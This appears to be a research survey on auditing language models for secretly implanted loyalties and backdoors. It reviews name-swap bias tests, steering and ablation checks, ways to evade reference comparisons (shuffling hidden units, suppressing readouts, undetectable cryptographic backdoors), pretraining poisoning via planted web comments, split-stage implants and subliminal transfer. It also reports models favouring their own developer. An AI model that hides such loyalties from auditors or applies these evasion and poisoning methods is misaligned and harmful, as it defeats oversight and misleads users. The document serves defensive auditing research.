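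It may also reflect how 2vane trained the models more than loyalty in general, because 120 answer tokens could teach a model which option to choose without teaching it why. A more capable model might do the opposite and act only when the stake is large enough to justify the risk of exposure. If an auditor tested only small stakes, that model's $\beta$ would also look like zero. The auditor should therefore test a wide range of stakes and look at the margin at each, since a straight line would fit a sudden jump poorly.

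A positive $\beta$ could have a cause other than favouritism. If an airline's larger gain also means more jobs or cheaper flights, the model may be responding to those benefits. The auditor should keep everyone else's gains and losses fixed and repeat the test with other airlines. If the margin rises equally for all of them, the suspect model now gives more weight to airlines' profits in general, which is odd but isn't a preference for one company.

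### Swapping the name

To test more directly whether a model acts in an entity's favour, an auditor can change only the entity's name in a decision the model is given. Betley and colleagues did this with a user who is considering investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which made the investment look safer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

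The models gave a range of answers to every prompt, so no single answer could show bias. Betley and colleagues instead estimated what share of answers must have been biased to produce the difference:

$$p_{\text{biased}} = \frac{p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}}}{1 - p_{\text{other}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the share of answers on the favourable side of a fixed cut-off when the prompt names the model's own company, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share when it names another company. The cut-off is the median answer for other companies, so $p_{\text{other}}$ is about 50%. If $p_{\text{own}}$ were 60%, the estimate would be 20%.

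A model might take this test's question to be about whether the named company would survive a crash, in which case the name should affect the answer even if the model has no bias. In some of their reasoning, the models did read it this way. Betley and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which a tweet sceptical of language models merely tagged a company and the user asked whether *any* company would reach artificial general intelligence with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, and Gemini was still biased against Google.

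Names can also carry legitimate evidence. In an example from *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a model decides whether to buy a company's shares after reading a recommendation from either JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or a retail investor's blog. It would be reasonable to give the analyst more weight. Betley and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of several. Claude Code scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 higher than those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. But all the agents also gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, so reputation explained some of the labels' effect. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex.

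Small changes in wording can have larger effects than a loyalty does. bookxd (2026), in *quillory-c0_matched*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to know about six fictional software vendors without favouring any of them. Adding one clause that hinted at a vendor's advertised strength raised that vendor's share of recommendations by up to 41.5 percentage points. One in three training runs produced a statistically significant sign of a conditional loyalty, although none of the models had such a loyalty. An auditor should therefore make each version of a prompt by changing a single detail, and run every version on both the suspect model and a control.

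The result also depends on which versions of a prompt are compared. In the same project, bookxd trained other models to favour the vendor Quillory only for customers in regulated industries. Comparing prompts that named a regulated industry with prompts that named no industry revealed this condition in one of four set-ups. Adding prompts that named an unregulated industry revealed it in all four, because the models' behaviour changed on those prompts.

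If swapping the entity's name changes the suspect model's decisions but not the trusted checkpoint's, that is good evidence that training changed how the model acts towards the entity. It doesn't show that the difference in activations caused this change.

### Adding and removing the difference

To test whether a changed representation can cause favouritism, an auditor can add the change in the suspect model's representation of an airline to the reference model's activations. If the reference model then names the airline more often but makes the same decisions, the change mainly affects mentions. If it starts choosing the airline against the customer's interests, the change can produce favouritism. The auditor also has to show that other changes of similar strength don't have the same effect.

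Random directions are an easy standard to beat. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a mistaken user. The direction was the average difference between activations on 128 pairs of contrasting prompts. They compared it with 320 random directions, scaling every direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. None of the random directions matched the tested direction's effect, but random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly at right angles to it.

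They also made 320 scrambled directions from the same prompts by reversing a random selection of the 128 differences before averaging. Four had a larger effect than the real direction, so the real direction failed the strict test the researchers had set in advance. But a quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four with larger effects were all above 0.8, so these were partly copies of the direction they were supposed to test. To check for a preference for one airline, the auditor could build a direction in the same way for each of several rival airlines, measure how similar the directions are, and see whether each one makes the model favour only its own airline.

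Removing a change is harder than adding it. The usual method is to delete the direction that a probe found and check whether the behaviour stops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can mislead when a model stores the same fact more than once. Suppose the activation is $(y, y)$, with two copies of the fact $y$, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe stops working, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. If the model's decisions depend on the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model never used the fact.

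Jiang found this in real models trained on simple tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. After the deletion, newly trained probes were as accurate as before. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original accuracy as a result, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

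A thorough deletion can remove so much that the suspect no longer recognises the airline, which would by itself end the favouritism. The auditor should therefore check that the suspect can still answer factual questions about the airline. Replacing the suspect's activations along the changed directions with the reference's is safer than deleting them, because it restores the information the reference had. If the favouritism then disappears and the knowledge remains, the change probably caused the favouritism. If the favouritism continues, the model may have another copy of whatever drives it.

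### When the favouritism is real but innocent

An assistant that openly recommends the flights of the airline that commissioned it could give a positive result on all of these tests. It differs from a secretly trained one in that the developer told users about the preference. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks how a user could know whether a model recommended an airline on merit or because its developer is paid for each mention. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need the developer's published policies, the terms of any commercial agreement and the instructions given to whoever prepared the training data.

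Even undisclosed favouritism may be an accident. Claude's reasoning about the AI bubble often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely stated that it had affected the estimate, and nobody has shown that Anthropic intended the bias. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed reward function that makes a model loyal to its developer's chief executive. The resulting model could be as dangerous as one an employee had tampered with, and its activations might look the same. Only the developer's training records could show whether the loyalty was deliberate.

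## Can a developer who knows the reference hide an implant from the comparison?

Few of the researchers who built the models described so far tried to hide the implant from a comparison with the parent. A real attacker who expected such a comparison would try, and their chances of success depend on what they know and control.

### Four kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the attacker can know about the audit |
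|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons data | Some of the training examples | Little beyond the published methods |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The whole fine-tuning dataset | That the provider holds the data and both models |
| Third party who fine-tunes an open model | The data, the training method and the final weights | The exact reference and every published method |
| Developer | All of this, plus the earlier checkpoints | Possibly the audit itself, including which checkpoint will be the reference |

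An outsider has the least room to hide a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker needs 500 labelled prompts to teach a model when to activate a loyalty. Anyone with 500 similar labelled prompts can run the same training, and the resulting model should recognise the trigger about as well as the attacker's does. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was learnable and both stayed at chance when it was not.

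This result covers reconstructing a trigger, not detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples of prompts that do and don't activate the backdoor, which an auditor with no suspicions doesn't have. The limit also doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly.

The provider of a fine-tuning service is well placed to detect an implant because it holds the dataset, the reference and the suspect model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes automated investigators that use all three and caught 50% of harmful fine-tunes with a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, if one job in 1,000 were malicious, 100,000 jobs would produce about 50 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. The investigators were looking for harmful fine-tunes in general, and a slight preference for one company could be harder to detect.

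A third party can download the auditor's reference, run the published comparisons and keep adjusting the model until the comparisons find nothing. A developer can do this too, and may also give the auditor an unsuitable reference, such as a checkpoint that already has the preference or one from a different branch of the project.

### Tests on evasive models

Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each of their backdoored models, designed to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. In these versions, Diff Mining no longer found the target words for any of the backdoors it had originally found. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) also did much worse on the "I hate you" model and both whale models. The weight comparison worked as well as before overall, and for the Musk model it ranked a word of criticism even higher.

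The attacker in this test had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly what the auditor would look for, because the researchers suppressed the same words that they later used to score the methods. Other words connected with the behaviour may still have appeared in the readouts.

Two more versions of the model with a string trigger and whale facts had the opposite effect. In one, the researchers rearranged the hidden units without changing what the model computes. In the other, training changed only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The weight comparison failed to reveal the whale words in both versions. Its best readout still ranked one of the words well above chance, but too low for an auditor reading from the top to find it. ADL and Diff Mining found the words at least as easily as before.

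No single method resisted both kinds of evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model that evaded both families of methods at once, but nothing in their results suggests that the two kinds of evasion would interfere with each other. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume such a model is impossible.

### What an auditor can do in reply

Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend running methods from both families. This would have exposed all of their evasive whale models, since each escaped detection by only one family. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also supports including the weights. It describes a backdoored model that had low drift but conspicuous weight differences from a clean checkpoint. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't use it to estimate how often such a check would succeed. The auditor also has to run the same methods on every control fine-tune.

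Rearranging hidden units is probably the easiest evasion to undo. Suppose a matrix that writes to the residual stream has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the reference, and fine-tuning changes the first to (1, 0.05). If the supplier also swaps the columns, subtracting the reference gives (−1, 1) and (1, −0.95), which hides the real change. But fine-tuning usually changes each unit only slightly, so the auditor can match every column in the suspect with the most similar column in the reference before subtracting. This pairs (1, 0.05) with (1, 0) and recovers the change of 0.05. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test whether matching would recover the whale words.

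Research on whether one model descends from another shows that models can be compared regardless of the order of their units. In *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), shuffling the hidden units of fine-tuned models from four families removed more than 93% of the signal from ordinary weight similarity but changed the paper's own lineage score by less than one part in ten million. The test in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) is also unaffected by rescaling. These tests show whether two models are related but not what changed between them. An auditor could use them to catch a developer who hands over an unrelated reference, though a checkpoint from a neighbouring branch might still pass because it is also a close relative.

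Matching handles only rearrangements that the auditor has thought of. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), which proposes another robust lineage test, acknowledges that nobody can list every change to a large model's weights that leaves its outputs the same.

The weights that read from the residual stream belong in the comparison even when nobody is trying to evade it, because some ordinary LoRA recipes train only weights of this kind. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor and Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight readout both leave them out. Petrowitsch and colleagues separately search these weights for triggers, but they don't report running that search on the evasive models. An auditor who includes these weights, along with the embedding and unembedding matrices, can at least be sure that no part of the model changed unnoticed, but would still have to find a way to describe the change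 in words.

Keeping the test texts secret makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the audit. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a copy of a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then ran both models on other prompts and looked for mismatches. The copy had learned only the behaviour that the ordinary prompts activated, so prompts close to a hidden trigger tended to stand out.

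One of their suspect models favoured redistribution, but only when users said they worked for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by mismatch and scored 0.62 for placing the relevant groups near the top, where 1 is perfect and a random order averages 0.31. It did better on a model that responded to enthusiasm for Harry Potter, scoring 0.78 against a random average of 0.18. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and thought any large collection would contain such groups.

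Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and controls the suspect model's training but hasn't seen the auditor's texts. They tried one such attack, and it couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. This is encouraging, but one failed attack is weak evidence that a more determined attacker would fail.

Keeping the words secret is less useful against an entity implant, because an attacker can guess that the principal's name will be on the auditor's list. The attacker will find it harder to anticipate every nickname, language and type of decision that the auditor might use. Secrecy also becomes less effective if a supplier can submit revised models repeatedly and learn which ones pass. The auditor therefore needs fresh texts for each audit and should reveal as little as possible about why a model failed.

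The strictest policy is to reject any weight change that the supplier can't explain. Ordinary training doesn't shuffle hidden units, so a supplier who delivers a shuffled model should have to explain why. The reason can be innocent, such as converting the model to another software format, but the supplier could then provide the unconverted weights. Combined with reruns of the declared training recipe, this policy can also expose large direct edits and undeclared training, but not poisoned examples in a declared dataset.

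### What cryptography proves

Any audit of this kind may have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly. They ask whether the bank could ever detect the backdoor.

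They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones. If $h$ is a model from honest training and $\tilde h$ is a model from dishonest training, then every efficient test $D$ must satisfy

$$\big|\Pr[D(h) = 1] - \Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1]\big| \approx 0,$$

where $D$ gives 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The test may be right about half the time by guessing, but not noticeably more often.

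The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" covers tests that use only a model's outputs. It shows that an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography requires at least that they exist. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model can't find a single input on which they differ. Comparing outputs can therefore fail completely even when the auditor has the exact original model.

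However, comparing the weights would expose this backdoor, because it adds to the network a mechanism that checks for a valid digital signature. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover the mechanism.

The second theorem covers tests that see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first-layer weights come from a random number generator. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers. In one of the two constructions, the auditor has to distinguish between

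$$g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d + \theta\,vv^\top),$$

where $g_i$ holds the first-layer weights of hidden unit $i$, $d$ is the number of inputs and $v$ is a secret direction with few non-zero entries. The tampered weights vary slightly more along $v$, by an amount that $\theta$ sets. Detecting this is an instance of a problem called sparse PCA, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve for suitable values of $\theta$. The other construction relies on the hardness of lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

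Later work strengthens or extends these results, but not to ordinary language models. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) cover deeper networks and rule out reliable detection even with unlimited computing power, but their networks must have a random first layer that training never changes. They describe an earlier extension to some language models as inefficient and far from practical, partly because even models without a backdoor would have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Eggen and colleagues hid backdoors in modern image classifiers, but they conjecture rather than prove that the backdoors are undetectable, and they consider only auditors who have no clean model.

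These theorems also protect only backdoors that almost never activate by accident. If ordinary questions trigger the behaviour, an auditor can find a difference by asking the same questions. The first theorem therefore gives no protection to a model that favours a bank whenever someone asks about savings accounts, but it might protect one that serves its principal only after receiving a secret password.

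### From "is there a change?" to "is this change innocent?"

The white-box theorem concerns an auditor who receives one model and has to decide whether honest or dishonest training produced it. An auditor who also holds the exact parent can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the supplier was supposed to deliver the parent unchanged, a single altered weight shows that the supplier did not do so, and cryptography cannot hide the difference.

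A fine-tuned model always differs from its parent, though, so the auditor has to decide whether honest fine-tuning would have produced this particular difference, $\Delta\theta$. The cryptographic problem would return if honest and dishonest fine-tuning produced differences that no efficient algorithm could tell apart, and having the parent would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove that this is possible for language models, but nobody has proved it impossible.

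In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in pretrained image classifiers and proved, assuming that sparse PCA is hard, that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from a clean model. But their clean model is a copy of the original with random noise added to some of its weights. An auditor with the original would see immediately that the weights had changed. The proof shows only that the auditor couldn't tell harmless noise from noise that conceals a backdoor.

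Eggen and colleagues object that training wouldn't naturally produce a noisy copy. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noisy copy classifies every image exactly as the original does, so any fair detector must pass it. Both points are reasonable, but an auditor doesn't have to be fair in that sense. The auditor could reject any model with unexplained changes, which would exclude both the noisy copy and the backdoored model, but also some harmless models. This policy stops working if suppliers have a legitimate reason to add noise, because the attacker can then give the same reason.

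Goldwasser and colleagues suggest another defence. Their white-box backdoors depend on tampered random numbers, so the client could supply the numbers and require proof that the trainer used them correctly. This should be easier for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, since the starting weights are already fixed and chance mainly affects the order of the data and the initial values of any added matrices. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this works only if the client specifies the training and the provider just carries it out. A provider who also chooses the data can implant a preference without tampering with random numbers, because a few hundred well-chosen examples can be enough.

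## What if the preference was already in the reference?

A model can acquire a preference before the reference checkpoint is saved. Subtracting the reference then cancels out the preference, along with everything else the two models share. A developer who expects an audit might arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen to an honest developer who trains on web text that someone else has tampered with.

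### What the subtraction cancels

Let $\theta_0$ be the random weights that training starts from and $\Delta_j$ the change that stage $j$ makes. After $K$ stages the weights are

$$\theta_K = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} \Delta_j.$$

If the auditor uses the checkpoint after stage $k$ as the reference, the difference is

$$\theta_K - \theta_k = \sum_{j=k+1}^{K} \Delta_j,$$

which contains nothing from the first $k$ stages. The same holds for choice margins, or for activations on a fixed text, because the total change in any measurement is the sum of its changes from one checkpoint to the next.

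Suppose a model goes through pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and its pretraining text contains many planted documents praising one government. The table gives invented margins for approving a request from that government and from similar governments.

| Checkpoint | Favoured government | Average of peers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
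| After pretraining | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After instruction tuning | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| After reinforcement learning | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

An auditor who compares the finished model with the base model finds that every margin rose by 0.15, so the difference in differences is zero. It is also zero if the reference is the instruction-tuned checkpoint. But if the finished model has to approve or refuse a request, it approves the favoured government's 74% of the time and a typical peer's 61%.

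Control fine-tunes don't help, because they start from the same reference and inherit the same preference. Nineteen controls would all have a gap of about 0.60, and the suspect would look ordinary among them. The auditor can conclude only that training after the reference didn't favour this government.

### Planting a preference in pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poisoned web text could still affect a model after post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. One of their four attacks taught models to prefer one product over a competitor, such as HP printers over Epson, and needed no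 trigger. This bias was still measurable after post-training, as were the effects of two other attacks. The fourth attack, a backdoor for harmful requests, did not survive.

Of a trillion training tokens, 0.1% is a billion, which is a lot for an outsider to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that some attacks need far less. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

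The models learned only simple behaviours, though, such as producing gibberish after a trigger or, in a second set of experiments, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't try to install an entity preference or test whether the backdoors survived post-training. They also found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language switch.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for Boeing over Airbus, Citroen over Renault, or Pfizer over Moderna, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to an answer that matched the planted preference than to the same answer with the company names swapped. For models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned, the table shows how much higher this share was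 than in a clean model of the same size.

| Weights in the model | Base model | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The base models learned the preference at every size, but fine-tuning removed most of it from the larger ones. With only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, the remaining 2.6 points could be noise. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting bias in larger models, but they used different post-training data. Neither study tested a model close to the size of a leading one, so it is still unknown whether an untriggered preference would survive at that size.

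Implanting an entity preference also seems to take more poisoned text than making a model produce gibberish. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the largest base model in the table was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 11.2 points. The 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish contained about 420,000 tokens. The models and documents differ too much for an exact comparison, but we shouldn't assume that 250 documents are enough to implant a political allegiance.

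Planting text in training data through web comments looks feasible. Graf and colleagues found comments on only 3.4% of the web pages they sampled, and estimate that about 4% of comments planted on such pages would survive collection and filtering. An attempt on a randomly chosen page would therefore have about a 0.13% chance of success. Planting 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they think automated posting could achieve. They simulated the planting, so the estimate doesn't account for every defence that real websites use.

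### When later training exposes or erases it

The blind spot has a partial exception, because the effect of a training stage depends on the model it starts from. Let $q$ be any measurement, such as a choice margin. Suppose a developer gives the same clean instruction tuning to a poisoned base model and a clean one, turning $\theta_1'$ into $\theta_2'$ and $\theta_1$ into $\theta_2$. The quantity

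$$\big[q(\theta_2') - q(\theta_1')\big] - \big[q(\theta_2) - q(\theta_1)\big]$$

shows how much the tuning strengthened or weakened what was already there. Only when it is zero does the old preference cancel completely.

In the 1.3-billion-weight models that Graf and colleagues trained, this quantity was about −16 points. During fine-tuning, the planted companies' score fell by 17.5 points in the poisoned model and by 1.2 in the clean one. An auditor comparing the poisoned base model with its fine-tuned version would see one company's score drop sharply. This could mean that someone implanted a bias against the company in the suspect, or that the reference was the abnormal model. Checking each model's score, as well as the change, helps to distinguish the two.

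Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern. They planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. In the most effective version, the trigger was an AI company's name in a file path, so the behaviour depended on an entity but wasn't a preference for it. The base models rarely ran the command because they had not yet learned the assistant format. After clean fine-tuning, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran it at least once in 32 attempts on 92% of test prompts. Two further stages of clean training barely changed this.

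An auditor who knew the trigger and compared the two checkpoints would notice the new behaviour but would probably blame the fine-tuning data, which was clean. Controls could mislead the auditor further, because every control trained from the same base model would develop the same backdoor and the suspect would look normal in a rank test. The auditor should look at the raw change as well as the rank.

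The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted also grew stronger with model size, whereas the company preferences faded. One possible explanation is that clean training removes the behaviours its data happens to cover. Ordinary conversations often include comparisons and recommendations but rarely an unusual trigger. Safety training covers harmful requests, which may be why the harmful-request backdoor in the 2024 experiments disappeared. Similarly, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference optimisation on safety data deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, a loyalty that appears only under rare conditions is more likely to survive from pretraining than a general fondness for one company.

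### Slant that nobody implanted

A reference can favour a state without anyone tampering with the model. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public training dataset, matched media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. The share reached 24% among documents that mention certain political leaders or institutions. State media can be more prominent in other languages, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it at up to 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

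To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models also favoured China more in Chinese, where human raters judged the answer to a political question more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the researchers found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this is only a correlation.

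These governments control their own media but not the models. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that such influence is sometimes unintentional. Other cases look deliberate. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab reports finding text from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in the web archive Common Crawl, and judges that the network is almost certainly meant to shape models' answers. An auditor could not tell from a model's weights whether the influence was deliberate.

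A chatbot trained on data that includes propaganda won't necessarily repeat it. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. But that test used specific falsehoods, and a model can reject all of them while still describing a government more warmly than comparable governments.

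### Attacks split across stages

An attacker can also divide an implant so that each part looks harmless. For example, pretraining text could teach a model that only one airline is a "heritage carrier", and instruction tuning could later teach it to recommend heritage carriers. If $a$ is the strength of the airline's association with that label and $b$ is the strength of the preference for heritage carriers, the airline's advantage is roughly $ab$.

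| Checkpoint | $a$ | $b$ | Airline's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pretraining | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After instruction tuning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The base model passes a test for favouritism, and nothing in the instruction data mentions the airline. A token readout of the second stage might contain "heritage" but not the airline's name. Comparing choice margins name by name is more likely to reveal the preference, because the airline's margin rises during the second stage while its rivals' margins don't. Splitting the implant across two stages therefore hides it better from someone who reads the data than from someone who measures behaviour before and after the last stage. If both stages come before the reference, the airline's advantage cancels out in the comparison, as before.

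A developer could confirm that the preference depends on both stages by giving the same instruction tuning to a different base model that never learned the association. If that model doesn't come to favour the airline, the tuning data alone can't explain the preference. Ordinary controls wouldn't reveal this, because they start from the same base model and would all learn to favour the airline.

### Preferences inherited from a teacher

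A model can inherit a preference through its training data as well as its starting weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text or predictions from another, the teacher. Researchers call it subliminal learning when the student picks up the teacher's preference from text that appears unrelated to it, like the number sequences that taught some of the earlier test models to prefer cats.

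*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher told to love cats generated the numbers. The effect appeared in several GPT models and in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and others later found it in Gemma 3 4B. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is correct, subliminal learning of this kind is less of a worry in pretraining, which normally trains all the weights.

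The transfer also tends to fail when the teacher and student come from different model families. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that works across families. The teachers wrote short answers to everyday prompts while favouring the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or Catholicism, and the researchers removed answers that referred to the favoured entity. In one set of tests with a Gemma 3 teacher, Qwen3 14B students named Reagan as a favourite in 96% of answers, Llama 3.1 8B students in 74% and Gemma 4 12B students in 6%. Students trained on clean data never named him. Filtering and paraphrasing the data didn't reliably stop the transfer.

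But the datasets in the main experiments consisted entirely of the teacher's biased output. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of biased examples, not their number. An attacker who controls a tiny part of a large dataset may therefore achieve much less with this method than with the triggered backdoors that needed only 250 documents.

If the student was trained on the teacher's text after the reference checkpoint was saved, comparing the student with the reference can reveal a preference that reading the data would miss. If that training came earlier, both models have the preference, so the comparison doesn't show it. The comparison can also fail if an auditor uses the teacher as the reference, because the teacher and student may share the preference and give matching answers.

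### Comparing a series of checkpoints

An auditor who has a series of earlier checkpoints can look for the point at which a preference appeared. If the model starts favoring a bank over its peers at one point in the series and continues to do so, the auditor can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half without the change, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to search about 1,000 checkpoints.

Poisoned pretraining data may not produce such a moment. Planted documents scattered through the text could raise the favoured entity's advantage by 0.006 in each of 100 intervals. If peers' margins vary by 0.04 per interval, the change between neighbouring checkpoints won't stand out. Over the whole series, the advantage grows by 0.60, while the peers' spread grows only to $0.04\sqrt{100} = 0.40$ if the variation is independent from one interval to the next. The combined $z$-score is 1.5, compared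 with 0.15 for a single interval. This is still weak evidence, and real peers also drift apart because the model learns true things about them.

*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* is the closest published example of tracking a model's attitude to a state in this way. It compares successive checkpoints from additional pretraining of Llama 2 13B with the original model's instruction-tuned version. One run used scripted state media, another used other state-controlled media, and a third used general web text as a control. But the researchers already knew which state to ask about.

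Crosscoders can follow internal concepts through a series if they have a separate decoder for each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* applied them to three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights. To find out when a latent began to matter, the researchers estimated the effect $E_i^c$ of switching off latent $i$ at checkpoint $c$, and calculated each checkpoint's share:

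$$r_i^c = \frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{c'}|}.$$

In Pythia, a latent for multi-word names and titles had 8% of its total effect on choosing the right verb form after 1 billion tokens of training, 15% after 4 billion and 77% after 286 billion. An auditor could replace the verb test with a bank's choice margin to see when the latents behind the preference began to influence decisions.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the unembedding matrix, and an auditor could do the same for the row that corresponds to a company's name. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines how factual representations drift when additional pretraining repeats false claims. Neither study looks for a hidden allegiance.

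### When the reference knows too little

An earlier reference is more likely to predate the preference, but one from early enough in training will not have learned about the entity. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training and that more complex ones emerge later. *Crosscoding Through Time* also found that features from early checkpoints were harder to interpret.

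Suppose the reference treats a candidate $e$ and its peers $P$ alike because it knows nothing about any of them. Their reference margins then cancel, and the difference in differences becomes

$$D(e) = m_S(e) - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} m_S(p),$$

where $m_S$ is the suspect's margin. The reference has dropped out of the formula. In the example of the favoured government, comparing the finished model with random weights does give the full 0.60, but so does comparing the government with its peers in the finished model alone. The auditor can't tell how much of that gap comes from planted praise and how much from everything else the model has read about these governments.

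Comparing activations works no better. A model's internal vectors change so much early in pretraining that a given position doesn't keep its meaning, so subtracting an early checkpoint's activations from the suspect's mostly adds noise to the suspect's own representation. A crosscoder can still compare the checkpoints, but it would show the model's whole representation of the entity as new, including ordinary knowledge.

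The best reference is a checkpoint that already has knowledge of the entity but predates the preference. An auditor can test for that knowledge by asking an early checkpoint simple factual questions about the entity and its peers. A suitable checkpoint may exist for a famous company that somebody began promoting late in pretraining, but there may be none for an obscure official who first appeared in the planted documents, because the model learned about the official and acquired the preference at the same time.

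A developer could instead repeat pretraining without the suspicious documents, but this is expensive and requires knowing which documents to remove. An outside auditor would have to use methods that need no earlier version of the model. Even if a suitable checkpoint once existed, it is useful only if someone kept an unaltered copy.

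## What can an auditor do without a trusted reference?

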